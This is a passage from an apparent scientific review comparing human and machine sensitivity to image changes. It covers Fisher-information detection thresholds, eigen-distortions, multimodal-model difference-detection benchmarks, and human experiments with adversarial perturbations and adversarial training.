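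One can reasonably reply that the label is the only output a classifier is built to give. Experimenters also have to infer what human observers noticed from responses such as button presses. Similarly, according to *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Token Compression in Vision-Language-Action Models*, research on machines mainly defines a noticeable change by its effect on recognition, a model's written answers or task performance. In these terms, a classifier is like an observer who can remember only the name of what was in the first picture. This observer can't report a difference until the second picture gets another name, so x(K) is the first image in the series that the observer could tell from the original.

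Looking only at labels is the experimenter's choice. The network computes a score for every class, so an experimenter could instead compare the scores for two images, or the responses of an earlier layer. But an ordinary network has no noise, and almost any change to the pixels alters at least one of its numbers slightly, so a perfect comparison would put the detection threshold close to zero. To get a useful threshold, the experimenter has to assume that the responses vary from one viewing to the next, as they do in a brain.

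### Thresholds from Fisher information

Berardino and colleagues make that assumption. Their model responds to an image x with a list of numbers, f(x), and adds independent Gaussian noise to each. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let A be the matrix of rates at which each response changes with each pixel value. A small distortion of length α in the direction of a unit vector u shifts the average response by α‖Au‖.

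Now suppose an ideal observer takes a two-choice test. The observer gets one noisy response to the original and one to the distorted copy, knows which shift to look for, and picks the response that lies further in that direction. The gap between the two readings averages α‖Au‖. Its standard deviation is σ√2, because both readings contain noise. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

p = Φ( α‖Au‖ / (σ√2) )

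where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. This reaches 75% when the expression in brackets is 0.674, so the threshold is

T(u) = 0.954 · σ / ‖Au‖

The Fisher information matrix, J, measures how quickly the probabilities of the responses change as the image changes. For this kind of noise, J = AᵀA/σ², and the threshold becomes

T(u) = 0.954 / √(uᵀJu)

The more information the responses carry about a direction, the smaller the change an observer can detect in it.

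For example, an image with two pixels, a and b, might produce the responses 3(a + b) and a − b, each with a noise standard deviation of 1. The diagonal entries of J are then 10, and the off-diagonal entries are 8.

| Change | uᵀJu | Threshold (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pixels brighten equally | 18 | 0.22 |
| Only a brightens | 10 | 0.30 |
| a brightens and b darkens equally | 2 | 0.67 |

The directions in the first and last rows are eigenvectors of J, which means that J stretches them without turning them. The stretching factors, 18 and 2, are the eigenvalues. A change is always most noticeable along an eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and least noticeable along one with the smallest. Here the two thresholds differ by a factor of √(18/2), or 3. This ratio doesn't depend on σ, which is useful because nobody knows how much noise to assume for a network.

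Berardino and colleagues use a slightly different formula, a lower bound of β√(uᵀJ⁻¹u), where β accounts for the noise and the viewing conditions. It agrees with the derivation above for eigenvectors. For a change in a alone, with β = 0.954, it gives 0.50 instead of 0.30, because it describes an observer who doesn't know b has stayed the same.

Suppose a classifier labels the two pixels "left" if a is brighter and "right" if b is brighter. From the point (5, 1), the nearest label change is at a distance of 2.83, about four times the detection threshold in that direction, so the observer can detect the difference before the label changes. From (1.5, 1), the nearest label change is at 0.35, half the threshold, so the label changes before the observer can reliably detect anything. Brightening both pixels by the same amount is the easiest change to detect, and it never changes the label.

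The same calculation gives an adversarial perturbation if the only response measured is the classifier's final decision. For the cat-and-dog classifier, f is the lead of "cat" over "dog". The most noticeable direction is (3, 0, −4), the one the attack used. Every change at right angles to it is undetectable, including any change to the middle pixel alone. Which changes count as noticeable depends heavily on which part of the network the experimenter reads.

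### Eigen-distortions and human observers

Berardino and colleagues tested which part of a network best matches human vision. For each model and photograph, they computed the distortions predicted to be most and least noticeable, which they call eigen-distortions. They then measured how strong each had to be before people could see it.

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, J would have about 23 billion entries, too many to store comfortably. The researchers avoided storing J by using a method that only needs the product of J and an image. They started from white noise, multiplied it by J, rescaled the result to length 1 and repeated these steps until the result stopped changing. In the two-pixel example, (1, 0) becomes (10, 8) after one multiplication and (164, 160) after two, which is already almost exactly in the most noticeable direction. To find the least noticeable direction,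 they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of J and ran the procedure again.

They made distortions for six photographs, using six layers of VGG16, and ten observers took two-choice tests on them, with the threshold at 75% correct. Each layer's score was the average, over observers and photographs, of

ln(threshold for the least noticeable distortion / threshold for the most noticeable distortion)

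A high score means people, too, found one distortion much easier to see than the other. If people saw both equally well, the score would be zero. The score uses only the human thresholds, so it tests whether the model's two directions differ greatly for people, not whether the model predicted the right ratio.

The early layers of VGG16 were better than the later ones at predicting which distortions people would notice. For deeper layers, the distortions predicted to be most noticeable were easier for people to see, but in general so were those predicted to be least noticeable. Berardino and colleagues suggest that training may have made the later layers insensitive to too many changes. The network's design may also contribute. The deepest layer they tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some pixel changes must leave its responses almost unaffected, even if people can easily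 see them.

This matters for the first label change because the label comes from the network's output layer. VGG16, one of the classifiers Akan and colleagues attacked, matches human sensitivity best in layers far from the output.

A second experiment used 19 observers and the same number of photographs to test models that the researchers had fitted to people's ratings of distorted pictures. One was an ordinary four-layer network. Another combined the layers of VGG16 with adjustable weights. The third, the On-Off model, imitates the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex.

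| Model | Parameters fitted to the ratings | Correlation with new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 436,908 | 0.86 |
| Weighted VGG16 | 13 | 0.84 |
| On-Off model | 12 | 0.82 |

The three models are nearly equal on the usual test, correlation with ratings, with the On-Off model slightly behind. When tested with eigen-distortions, however, the On-Off model predicted human sensitivity much better than the other two. Those two did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16, which had not been fitted to ratings.

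The On-Off model divides its responses by the local brightness and then by the local contrast. Simpler versions that kept at least the division by brightness also outperformed every layer of VGG16. Such division reduces the effect of a given change in bright or busy surroundings, much as luminance and texture masking do in JND maps. Six photographs are a small sample, but the differences are informative because the distortions come from the extremes of each model's predictions, where a wrong model's errors can be largest.

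### Principal distortions and later work

Eigen-distortions require two sets of human thresholds for every model. Two models with similar extremes may also differ in between, where this test would miss it. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, instead find one pair of distortions that best separates a whole group of models. They define a model's sensitivity to a distortion ε as

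d(ε) = √(εᵀJε)

which is inversely proportional to the ideal observer's threshold. For two distortions, u and v, each model then has a single number, ln(d(u)/d(v)). The principal distortions are the u and v for which this number varies most among the models.

In the two-pixel model, u brightens both pixels equally and v changes them in opposite directions. The model needs three times as much change along v as along u, so it scores ln 3, or 1.10. A model that is equally sensitive in all directions scores 0, and one with the reverse preference scores −1.10. If people need 2.5 times as much change along v as along u, they score 0.92, and the two-pixel model is the closest to them. One can then discard the models furthest from people, compute a new pair of directions for the rest and repeat.

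Feather and colleagues have not yet run that experiment on people. They compared distorted pictures from four versions of the early-vision model by eye, and judged the full model and the simplest one closest to human thresholds. Berardino and colleagues' measurements also favour the full model, but the simplest one did worse in both kinds of test, so the pictures are only weak evidence.

The results for deep networks do not depend on human observers. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, was more sensitive than ResNet50 to distortions of textured, high-contrast areas, while ResNet50 was more sensitive in smooth areas. This difference held across 100 photographs and remained after training on images with altered textures. Adversarial training affected sensitivity more than architecture did. Standard networks of both designs were more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise, while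 most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and to shading around edges.

All these thresholds are local because J describes how responses change in an infinitesimally small region around the image, but a first flip lies at a finite distance. Feather and colleagues warn that J may be misleading if the network's responses curve sharply near the image. Gaussian noise of constant strength is also a poor description of neurons, whose variability usually grows with their activity.

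In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) used a network only to choose the directions in which to change an image, and used people's answers to find the boundary where the change became noticeable. They computed texture-like summaries of the responses in an early, a middle and a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50, and picked three components of variation from each. A computer altered a photograph in both directions along these components, adjusting the next image according to whether the participant could tell the last one from the original. People were less sensitive to changes in the early-layer summaries than in the late-layer ones.

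The researchers take this as a sign that the network matches people worse at the early stages, which seems to contradict the VGG16 result. But the two studies measured different things. Berardino and colleagues looked for the pixel changes that each layer responds to most and least, while Kamao and colleagues changed overall texture statistics and scaled each component by how much it varies among photographs. The networks were also trained differently.

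Another approach does without both classifiers and human ratings. Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, add noise to two images and compare the errors that an ideal noise remover would make on each, over a range of noise levels. The resulting distance gives more weight to changes that make an image much less typical of its kind. If images followed a Gaussian distribution, the distance would be

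√((x₁ − x₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x₁ − x₂))

with Σ the covariance of the images. A change of 3 in a direction where images have a standard deviation of 1 then counts as 3, but the same change counts as only 0.5 where the standard deviation is 6.

For real photographs, the researchers trained a noise remover on ImageNet images without their labels. The measure predicted people's judgements of similarity as well as or better than leading measures trained on such judgements. It also predicts local detection thresholds, with high sensitivity on smooth subjects such as a clear blue sky. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) applies related mathematics to the responses of groups of neurons. Its method takes more computation than calculating Fisher information because it requires running a trained diffusion model many times.

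### Asking a model whether two images differ

Multimodal models can be tested more directly, because they can take two images and answer a question about them. Chen and colleagues used this to define the LMM-JND, the smallest change that a large multimodal model reports. They built a set of 21,598 original images and 489,065 altered ones, and tested 20 models.

Each original image had a series of copies with increasing distortion, usually at 50 levels. The model was shown the original next to each copy in turn. It had to answer yes or no to whether there was a noticeable difference, for example in contrast, and explain its answer. A second language model checked whether the explanation contradicted the answer. If it did, the answer did not count.

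A model's answer may change from "yes" at one level to "no" at the next, so Chen and colleagues require three valid "yes" answers in a row. If the answers at levels 1 to 7 are no, no, yes, no, yes, yes and yes, the first JND is 5, not 3. This rule is a practical compromise between the two versions of the first-flip definition. To find the next JND, the procedure starts again with the image at level 5 as the new reference.

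The table gives the average level of the first JND. Lower numbers mean earlier detection, and the scales are not comparable between rows.

| Change | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2.24 | 7.76 | 8.69 |
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| JPEG compression | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 |
| Text watermark | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 |
| Camera angle | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

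The noise level appears to be the standard deviation in grey levels. Chen and colleagues call it the variance, but the PSNR they report for people, 41.2 decibels, fits a standard deviation of 2.24. If so, GPT-4o needed noise about three and a half times as strong as people did.

The tie on blur is little evidence that people and models are equally sensitive to it, because both nearly always detected level 1, the weakest blur tested. Only a finer scale, with levels below 1, could reveal a difference.

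The JPEG level is 101 minus the file's quality setting. GPT-4o reported a difference at a quality of about 60, while people noticed one only at about 48. The model may detect compression better, or it may just answer "yes" more readily. The procedure never shows two identical images, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Two-choice tests avoid this problem.

The human figures come from a different task, in which twelve people moved a slider to find the weakest distortion at which they saw the image flicker. Flicker draws the eye to small changes that a viewer might miss in two still pictures, so the task probably exaggerates the human advantage on noise and watermarks. GPT-4o's lead on JPEG is more surprising because the people had this help.

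The wording of the question also matters. When the question named the type of distortion, all four models that Chen and colleagues compared detected it at a lower level. Their average threshold fell by 38.4% for blur and by 68.1% for banding, the visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) averages each result over 25 versions of the prompt to account for the effect of wording.

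For some models, the thresholds mostly reflect invalid answers. More than 80% of the responses from several smaller models were unusable, typically because they were incomplete. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had a blur threshold of 47.69 out of 50, but this may only reflect a failure to answer in the required form, rather than an inability to detect heavy blur.

### Newer models and better tests

Several 2026 studies have tested newer models than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) showed models pairs of images and had them choose among four statements, one of which was that there was no difference. In 150 of the pairs, the only change was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the noise in all 150 pairs.

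That noise is about twice as strong as GPT-4o's threshold and nearly seven times as strong as the human threshold, so the perfect scores don't show that newer models have caught up with people. Scores on the same pairs varied widely, and Grok 4.3 scored 5.3%, well below the 25% expected from random choice. Grok 4.3 and three small open models missed low-level changes most often, answering "no difference" to between 48% and 81% of the questions about noise, texture, lighting and overall colour.

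Every pair in VDiff-Bench contains a change, so the "no difference" answer is always wrong. *DiffSpot* (2026) also includes unchanged pairs, which measure how often a model reports a difference that isn't there. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on only 0.4% of the unchanged web pages, but they also missed many real changes. GPT-5.4 found 48.8% of the easy ones and 12.2% of the hard ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 found 41.2% and 21.8%. The models had to find and describe these changes themselves, so their low scores can't be explained only by being too ready to answer "no difference" to questions like VDiff-Bench's.

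People, too, find it harder to describe a change than to detect it. In *DistortBench* (2026), three people identified the type of distortion in pictures. When at least two of them agreed, their answer was right for 61.9% of the very mild distortions and 77.2% of the very strong ones. They identified white noise only 37.5% of the time, even though people can easily detect weak noise when they compare an image with the original.

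In *OddGridBench*, Weng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the one icon in a grid that differed slightly in colour, size, rotation or position. People were right 87.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.3% and GPT-5 28.9%. For size differences of 5% to 15%, people scored 69.3% and both models scored 9.5%. As in a human experiment, accuracy rose as the difference grew.

Some of these errors come from misreporting the icon's location, since the model had to give its row and column. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 61.2% when neighbouring positions also counted as correct. Training made a much bigger difference. A 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL went from 17.1% to 82.6% after training on 30,000 similar grids, so its low initial score did not reflect a fixed limit on what it could detect.

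The closest match to a human JND experiment uses a network trained to compare images. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) tested such a network on pairs of charts that showed correlations of different strengths. The researchers simulated 100 participants and gave each one 400 pairs for every reference correlation. They then fitted a psychometric function to the answers and took the JND as the difference at which 75% were correct. They refitted earlier human data in the same way. The network's JNDs closely matched the human averages and followed Weber's law.

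*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* applies the same kind of comparison to general-purpose models. Its researchers placed two noise patches of different contrast side by side and varied which answer letter stood for which side, so that a model's preference for a letter would not be mistaken for a difference in perception. They recorded the model's choice on each trial and the raw scores behind it. An experimenter can use these scores to see how far the evidence has moved even when the answer stays the same, which can't be learned from the first flip alone.

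## What people can see of such perturbations

Akan and colleagues did not show their images to people, but other researchers have tested people with adversarial images from other attacks. Some of these tests measure the detection threshold, and others look for the size of change at which a person names the content differently. That size could be called a naming threshold, and it is the human counterpart of a classifier's flip distance.

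### Seeing that an image has been altered

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, made perturbations that change the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual system, then tested whether people could see them. Fifty people looked at two images in a row, for a tenth of a second each, and reported whether the two were completely identical. Half of the pairs were identical, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With perturbations of size 1, people were right 51% of the time. They were right 97.4% of the time when the two images were different photographs, so they were paying attention.

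Size 1 here means an L2 norm of 1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white is a larger change, with a size of √3, or about 1.73. Guo and colleagues convert a shift of 32/255 in every value to an L2 size of 48.7, which is consistent with colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly over such an image, a perturbation of size 1 changes each value by about two thirds of a grey level.

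An accuracy of 51% suggests that people detected the change in only 2% to 4% of the altered pairs, depending on how they answered when they saw no difference. The usual threshold of 75% correct must therefore be well above size 1, at least for such short displays. The first flips that Akan and colleagues report for ImageNet have an average L2 size of about 0.12, and most of such a small change would be lost in an ordinary image file. A brain-scan study, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), limited most of its images to perturbations of size 5 because pilot tests had found this to be below the detection threshold. If that is an L2 size on the same scale and for the same image size, it allows about 3.3 grey levels per value.

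Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested several perturbation sizes in an online survey of 330 people. Participants first saw examples of clean and altered pictures. They then viewed 50 pictures of birds, one at a time, and said whether each had been altered. The 50 pictures came from ten photographs, each shown in its original form and in four altered copies with L-infinity limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels.

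The researchers also attacked classifiers on the same collection of bird photographs, using the same norm, pixel scale and image size (224 by 224), so one table can show both the human and machine results. The last two columns give the share of images that a ResNet50 network still labelled correctly under AutoAttack.

| Largest change, in grey levels | People noticing the change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
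|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 73.7% | 34.6% |
| 1 | almost never | 0.15% | 27.8% |
| 2 | poor detection | 0.00% | 22.2% |
| 4 | more than half the time | 0.00% | 13.4% |
| 8 | over 80% of the time | 0.00% | 4.6% |

The ordinary network loses nearly all its correct labels to a change of one grey level, which people almost never notice. The adversarially trained network loses half of its correct labels at a change of between 2 and 4 grey levels, and people start to notice the changes in about the same range. Redgrave and Czajka tried two network designs with six versions of adversarial training each, and all twelve combinations lost half of their correct labels between 2 and 4 levels.

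The match is only rough, because a yes-or-no survey lacks the safeguards of a two-choice test and AutoAttack may overstate the flip distances. The low rate at one grey level does show that people did not call every image altered. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy here, and the trained network in the table recognises barely a third of the unaltered birds. Redgrave and Czajka's own method reduces this loss by leaving the most important parts of each picture unperturbed during training. Its best version raised the ResNet50's accuracy on unaltered birds to 57.2%, but under attacks of 8 grey levels it still classified only 1.6% of the images correctly, less than the network in the table.

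Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks of 8 grey levels, a common limit in research, are too easy to notice to count as truly successful. That may hold for their attack and their photographs, but attacks with the same limit on the largest change can differ in how visible they are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that take both images and text, asked people to sort 25 altered and 25 clean images. They flagged 42% of the altered images at a limit of 16 grey levels and only 27.4% at 8. They also made more mistakes on the clean images at 8 levels, as you would expect if they were partly guessing.

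The same researchers compared four attacks, all with an L-infinity limit of 16. Ten people each saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from the most visible attack, 54% from the next, and about 30% from each of the other two. The participants believed that half of the images were clean, but all 40 were altered. Because they had to pick 20, the four figures had to average about 50%, so they are not detection rates. The experiment does show that the choice of attack greatly affects how visible the changes are, even at the same limit.

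Fazlija and colleagues ask people to rate how strongly each image has been modified, rather than to choose between "altered" and "unaltered". Every participant rates both real and adversarial images, so a tendency to give high ratings affects the ratings of both. Six of the 106 images are attention checks, some with an obvious modification and others with an instruction to choose a particular answer.

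### Being led to another name

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tried to make people misname pictures. They optimised each perturbation against ten networks, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool human vision, which nobody can attack directly. They also put a filter in front of each network to mimic how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze.

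Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a burst of random black-and-white patterns to cut off further processing. Afterwards they chose between two names, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers set the perturbations' L-infinity size to 32 grey levels so that the changes would be noticeable on the screen but too small to change the name anyone would choose with enough time.

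Noise of that strength could cause errors just by covering up the animal. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size but broke its alignment with the picture. The upside-down version changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels given by two networks that had not been used to make the images, while the upright version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper, describes an experiment with the same design and number of participants and reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points.

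In another condition, neither of the two labels offered was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. Merely obscuring the aeroplane would not favour "dog" over "cat", so the perturbation must have carried some information about dogs that people could use.

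The effect shrinks when people can look for as long as they like. In an untimed version with cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues found an error rate of 13.5%, against 8.9% for the control, and they accept that the noise may have obscured important parts of the picture. To test whether weaker perturbations have any influence, they asked people to compare two pictures instead of naming one.

In the most informative of these experiments, people compared two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. One copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People could study both for as long as they wished before picking the one that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Because the answer that matched the network's changed with the question, a general preference for the cleaner or the noisier picture could not explain the results.

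When the perturbation changed each pixel by at most 2 grey levels (an L-infinity size of 2), the 389 participants chose the picture that the attack predicted on 52% of trials. Averaged over sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16, they did so between 55% and 57% of the time. These differences from 50% are statistically reliable but very small. At size 2, a neural network that had not been used to make the images chose the predicted picture on 85.3% of trials of the same kind. When people had to name single pictures, they made few errors even at size 16. Google DeepMind (2024) summarised the work by saying that machines no longer identify the original class, "but people still see it clearly".

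Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, found a similar difference between what the brain registers and what people report. They scanned the brains of 14 people who looked at 48 pictures for 300 milliseconds each. Noise of up to 48 grey levels had made the network VGG19 label every picture "gibbon". The brain responses differed slightly between types of noise, but people were no worse at judging whether a picture showed something animate. This judgement is easy, and people might have done worse with finer categories.

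As a perturbation grows, people notice it long before it changes what they would call the image. An ordinary classifier, however, can change its label on adversarial images made against it when the perturbation is still far too small for a person to detect.

### How adversarial training changes the comparison

An ordinary classifier relies partly on faint patterns that help predict the label but that people ignore. A tiny perturbation can reverse many of these patterns at once. Adversarial training repeatedly disrupts them, so the network learns to depend on features that survive any perturbation within the size limit used in training, such as larger shapes and stronger edges. An attacker must then alter those features to change the label, which takes a larger perturbation that looks more like a change to the image's content.

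Even perturbations made for ordinary networks contain some recognizable content, but it is hidden by noise that differs from one network to the next. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged 2,700 perturbations of the same photograph, made with 270 networks. Most of the noise cancelled out, leaving a negative image of the original object. People shown only the averaged perturbation picked the photograph's class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. A perturbation from a single network looked like noise, and VGG16 classified such perturbations no better than chance. Noise cancelling out across networks may be why the perturbations Elsayed and colleagues made with ten networks had some effect on people.

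Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, directly compared perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet50 and with versions adversarially trained at three different limits. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine names, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". Perturbation sizes are L2 norms for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the same measure that Guo and colleagues used.

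The ordinary network's perturbations barely affected people's answers, but when the perturbations came from a network trained at a limit of 3, about 90% of answers at size 30 no longer matched the original picture. When Gaziv and colleagues chose a wrong answer in advance and aimed the perturbation at it, people gave that answer 60% of the time at size 30, against 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, limited to the same size, did not have this effect. People did not lose the original name because they were rushed, since results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

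To compare people with machines, the researchers showed the same images to a second network of the same type but with different starting weights. People needed perturbations about twice as large as the network did to be misled equally often. Adversarial training had thus reduced a huge gap between people and networks to a factor of about two, for this type of network and this way of making images.

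People can see these perturbations. An L2 size of 30 typically changes each value by about 20 grey levels. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, an L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels allowed an L2 size of at most 12.2, and people noticed most of those changes. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an L2 size above about 20 is enough to mislead people by pasting an object into the picture. Gaziv and colleagues call size 30 small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and because random noise of size 30 does not affect how people name the pictures.

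The results also make it less clear what counts as a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues treat a changed label as wrong because a person with unlimited time would still give the old one. They foresaw that this standard would fail for images that mislead people even with unlimited time. If most people who study a changed picture of a dog call it a bird, a classifier that labels it "bird" has arguably identified what the picture now shows.

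*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could correctly label altered images that a classifier got wrong. An adversarially trained network correctly labelled 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images after AutoAttack changed them by up to 8 grey levels. Three members of the research team then labelled the 2,629 images on which the network failed, and on average got about 64% right. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, human accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. The network's score is about 17 points below that estimate and 26 points below 100%.

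The researchers judged 727 of the failures invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently turned one object into another. In the rest, the object had become hard to make out. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%.

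The attack did not cause all the human errors. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the same three people mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. The researchers acknowledge that three raters are too few, and all three worked on the project. These raters and GPT-4, which labelled only 44% of the altered images correctly, also decided which images were valid. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. A different rule would have given a different number of invalid images, although the obvious cases would still have counted as invalid.

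### Robust networks do not name things as people do

An adversarially trained network does not necessarily divide pictures into categories as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images on which two such networks disagree. An image generator produced candidates, and an optimiser adjusted them until one network confidently labelled the image, for example, "lion" and the other labelled it "race car". The search produced 1,008 images from four leading robust networks. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements for each image.

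People mostly agreed with one another. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each network predicted it 49% to 51% of the time on images designed to make that network disagree with another.

On each of these images, the two networks give opposite answers, so exactly one matches whichever label a person chooses. The four networks therefore had to average 50%, and their low scores show only that none of them was closer to people than the others. A better test used 17 other robust networks that were not involved in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is real, but it would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images came from a search for cases where robust networks disagree.

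Adversarial training also does little to prevent the opposite error, excessive invariance. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large changes to CIFAR-10 images while using the gradient to keep the network's label correct. At an L2 size of 16, the network still labelled every image correctly with almost full confidence, but a second network, standing in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of them. An adversarially trained network was just as easy to attack this way. Only five people took part in a pilot test, so the evidence on human viewers is thin.

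### Disputes over a fair comparison

The apparent gap between human and machine perception depends on what people are asked to do. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue that researchers often underestimate what people perceive because they ask for a full description. They studied speech that a computer recognises but that sounds like noise to people. In earlier research, nobody could write down the hidden messages. Lepori and Firestone instead asked people which of two clips contained speech, when one clip was the other played backwards. In further experiments, listeners supplied the last word of a familiar phrase or answered a sum such as "2 + 5". They succeeded at all these tasks, even though they could not easily transcribe the speech.

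Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to compare two pictures. Such a comparison can show that a perturbation influences people's judgments even when it is too weak to change what they call the picture.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which of the offered labels a machine had given a picture. In some pictures, only pixels near the border had been altered, and people had to work out, for instance, that the machine had labelled a daisy "jaguar". Zhou and Firestone report that people can do this. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that the agreement between people and machines is weak and varies greatly across people and images. They attribute much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses. If only one of the offered labels fits a picture's colours,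 for example, people can choose it without seeing the object it names. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement dropped to near chance.

This criticism only partly applies to Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, because both pictures came from the same photograph and the two questions required opposite choices. They also gave the network the same kind of choice, and a gap remained (52% against 85.3%), so insensitive questions cannot explain all of it.

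Researchers also disagree about viewing time. Elsayed and colleagues chose brief displays partly because they give the brain less time to use its feedback connections, so it should behave more like the networks they attacked. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, a study from 2026, varied the display from 8 to 267 milliseconds and gave people only 800 milliseconds to answer. It compared which ordinary and corrupted photographs people and machines got wrong, but did not use adversarial images. It concluded that the differences arise early, which suggests that hurrying people does not make them behave like a feedforward network.

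Comparing perturbation sizes across experiments also requires care. An L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels allows an L2 size of up to 12.2 on Redgrave and Czajka's 224-pixel images, but only 1.7 on Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images. Veerabadran and colleagues mostly used images of 256 by 256 pixels, where the limit would allow up to 13.9. The experiments of Guo and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues match in norm, scale and image size, but participants in one judged whether two images were identical, while those in the other named what an image showed, so perturbation size alone cannot explain a difference between their figures.

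The hardest problem in comparing people with networks is that nobody can compute gradients for a person, so an attack on people has to use a network as a stand-in, while an attack on a network uses that network's own weights. Gaziv and colleagues made the comparison fairer by testing a second network that had not guided the attack, though it had the same design and training as the first. The perturbation sizes found so far are upper bounds, like the distances found by attacks on classifiers, so people's true naming threshold could be much lower.

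Guo and colleagues' experiments on monkeys show how much more effective perturbations can become when the network that designs them is a better stand-in for the neurons. Each day, they recorded the neurons' responses to the perturbations and used those responses to improve the network that designed the next day's. From the second day to the sixth, the effect of perturbations of size 1 on the neurons grew 2.7 times. Fitting a network to people's answers might likewise reveal smaller changes that make them name a picture differently.
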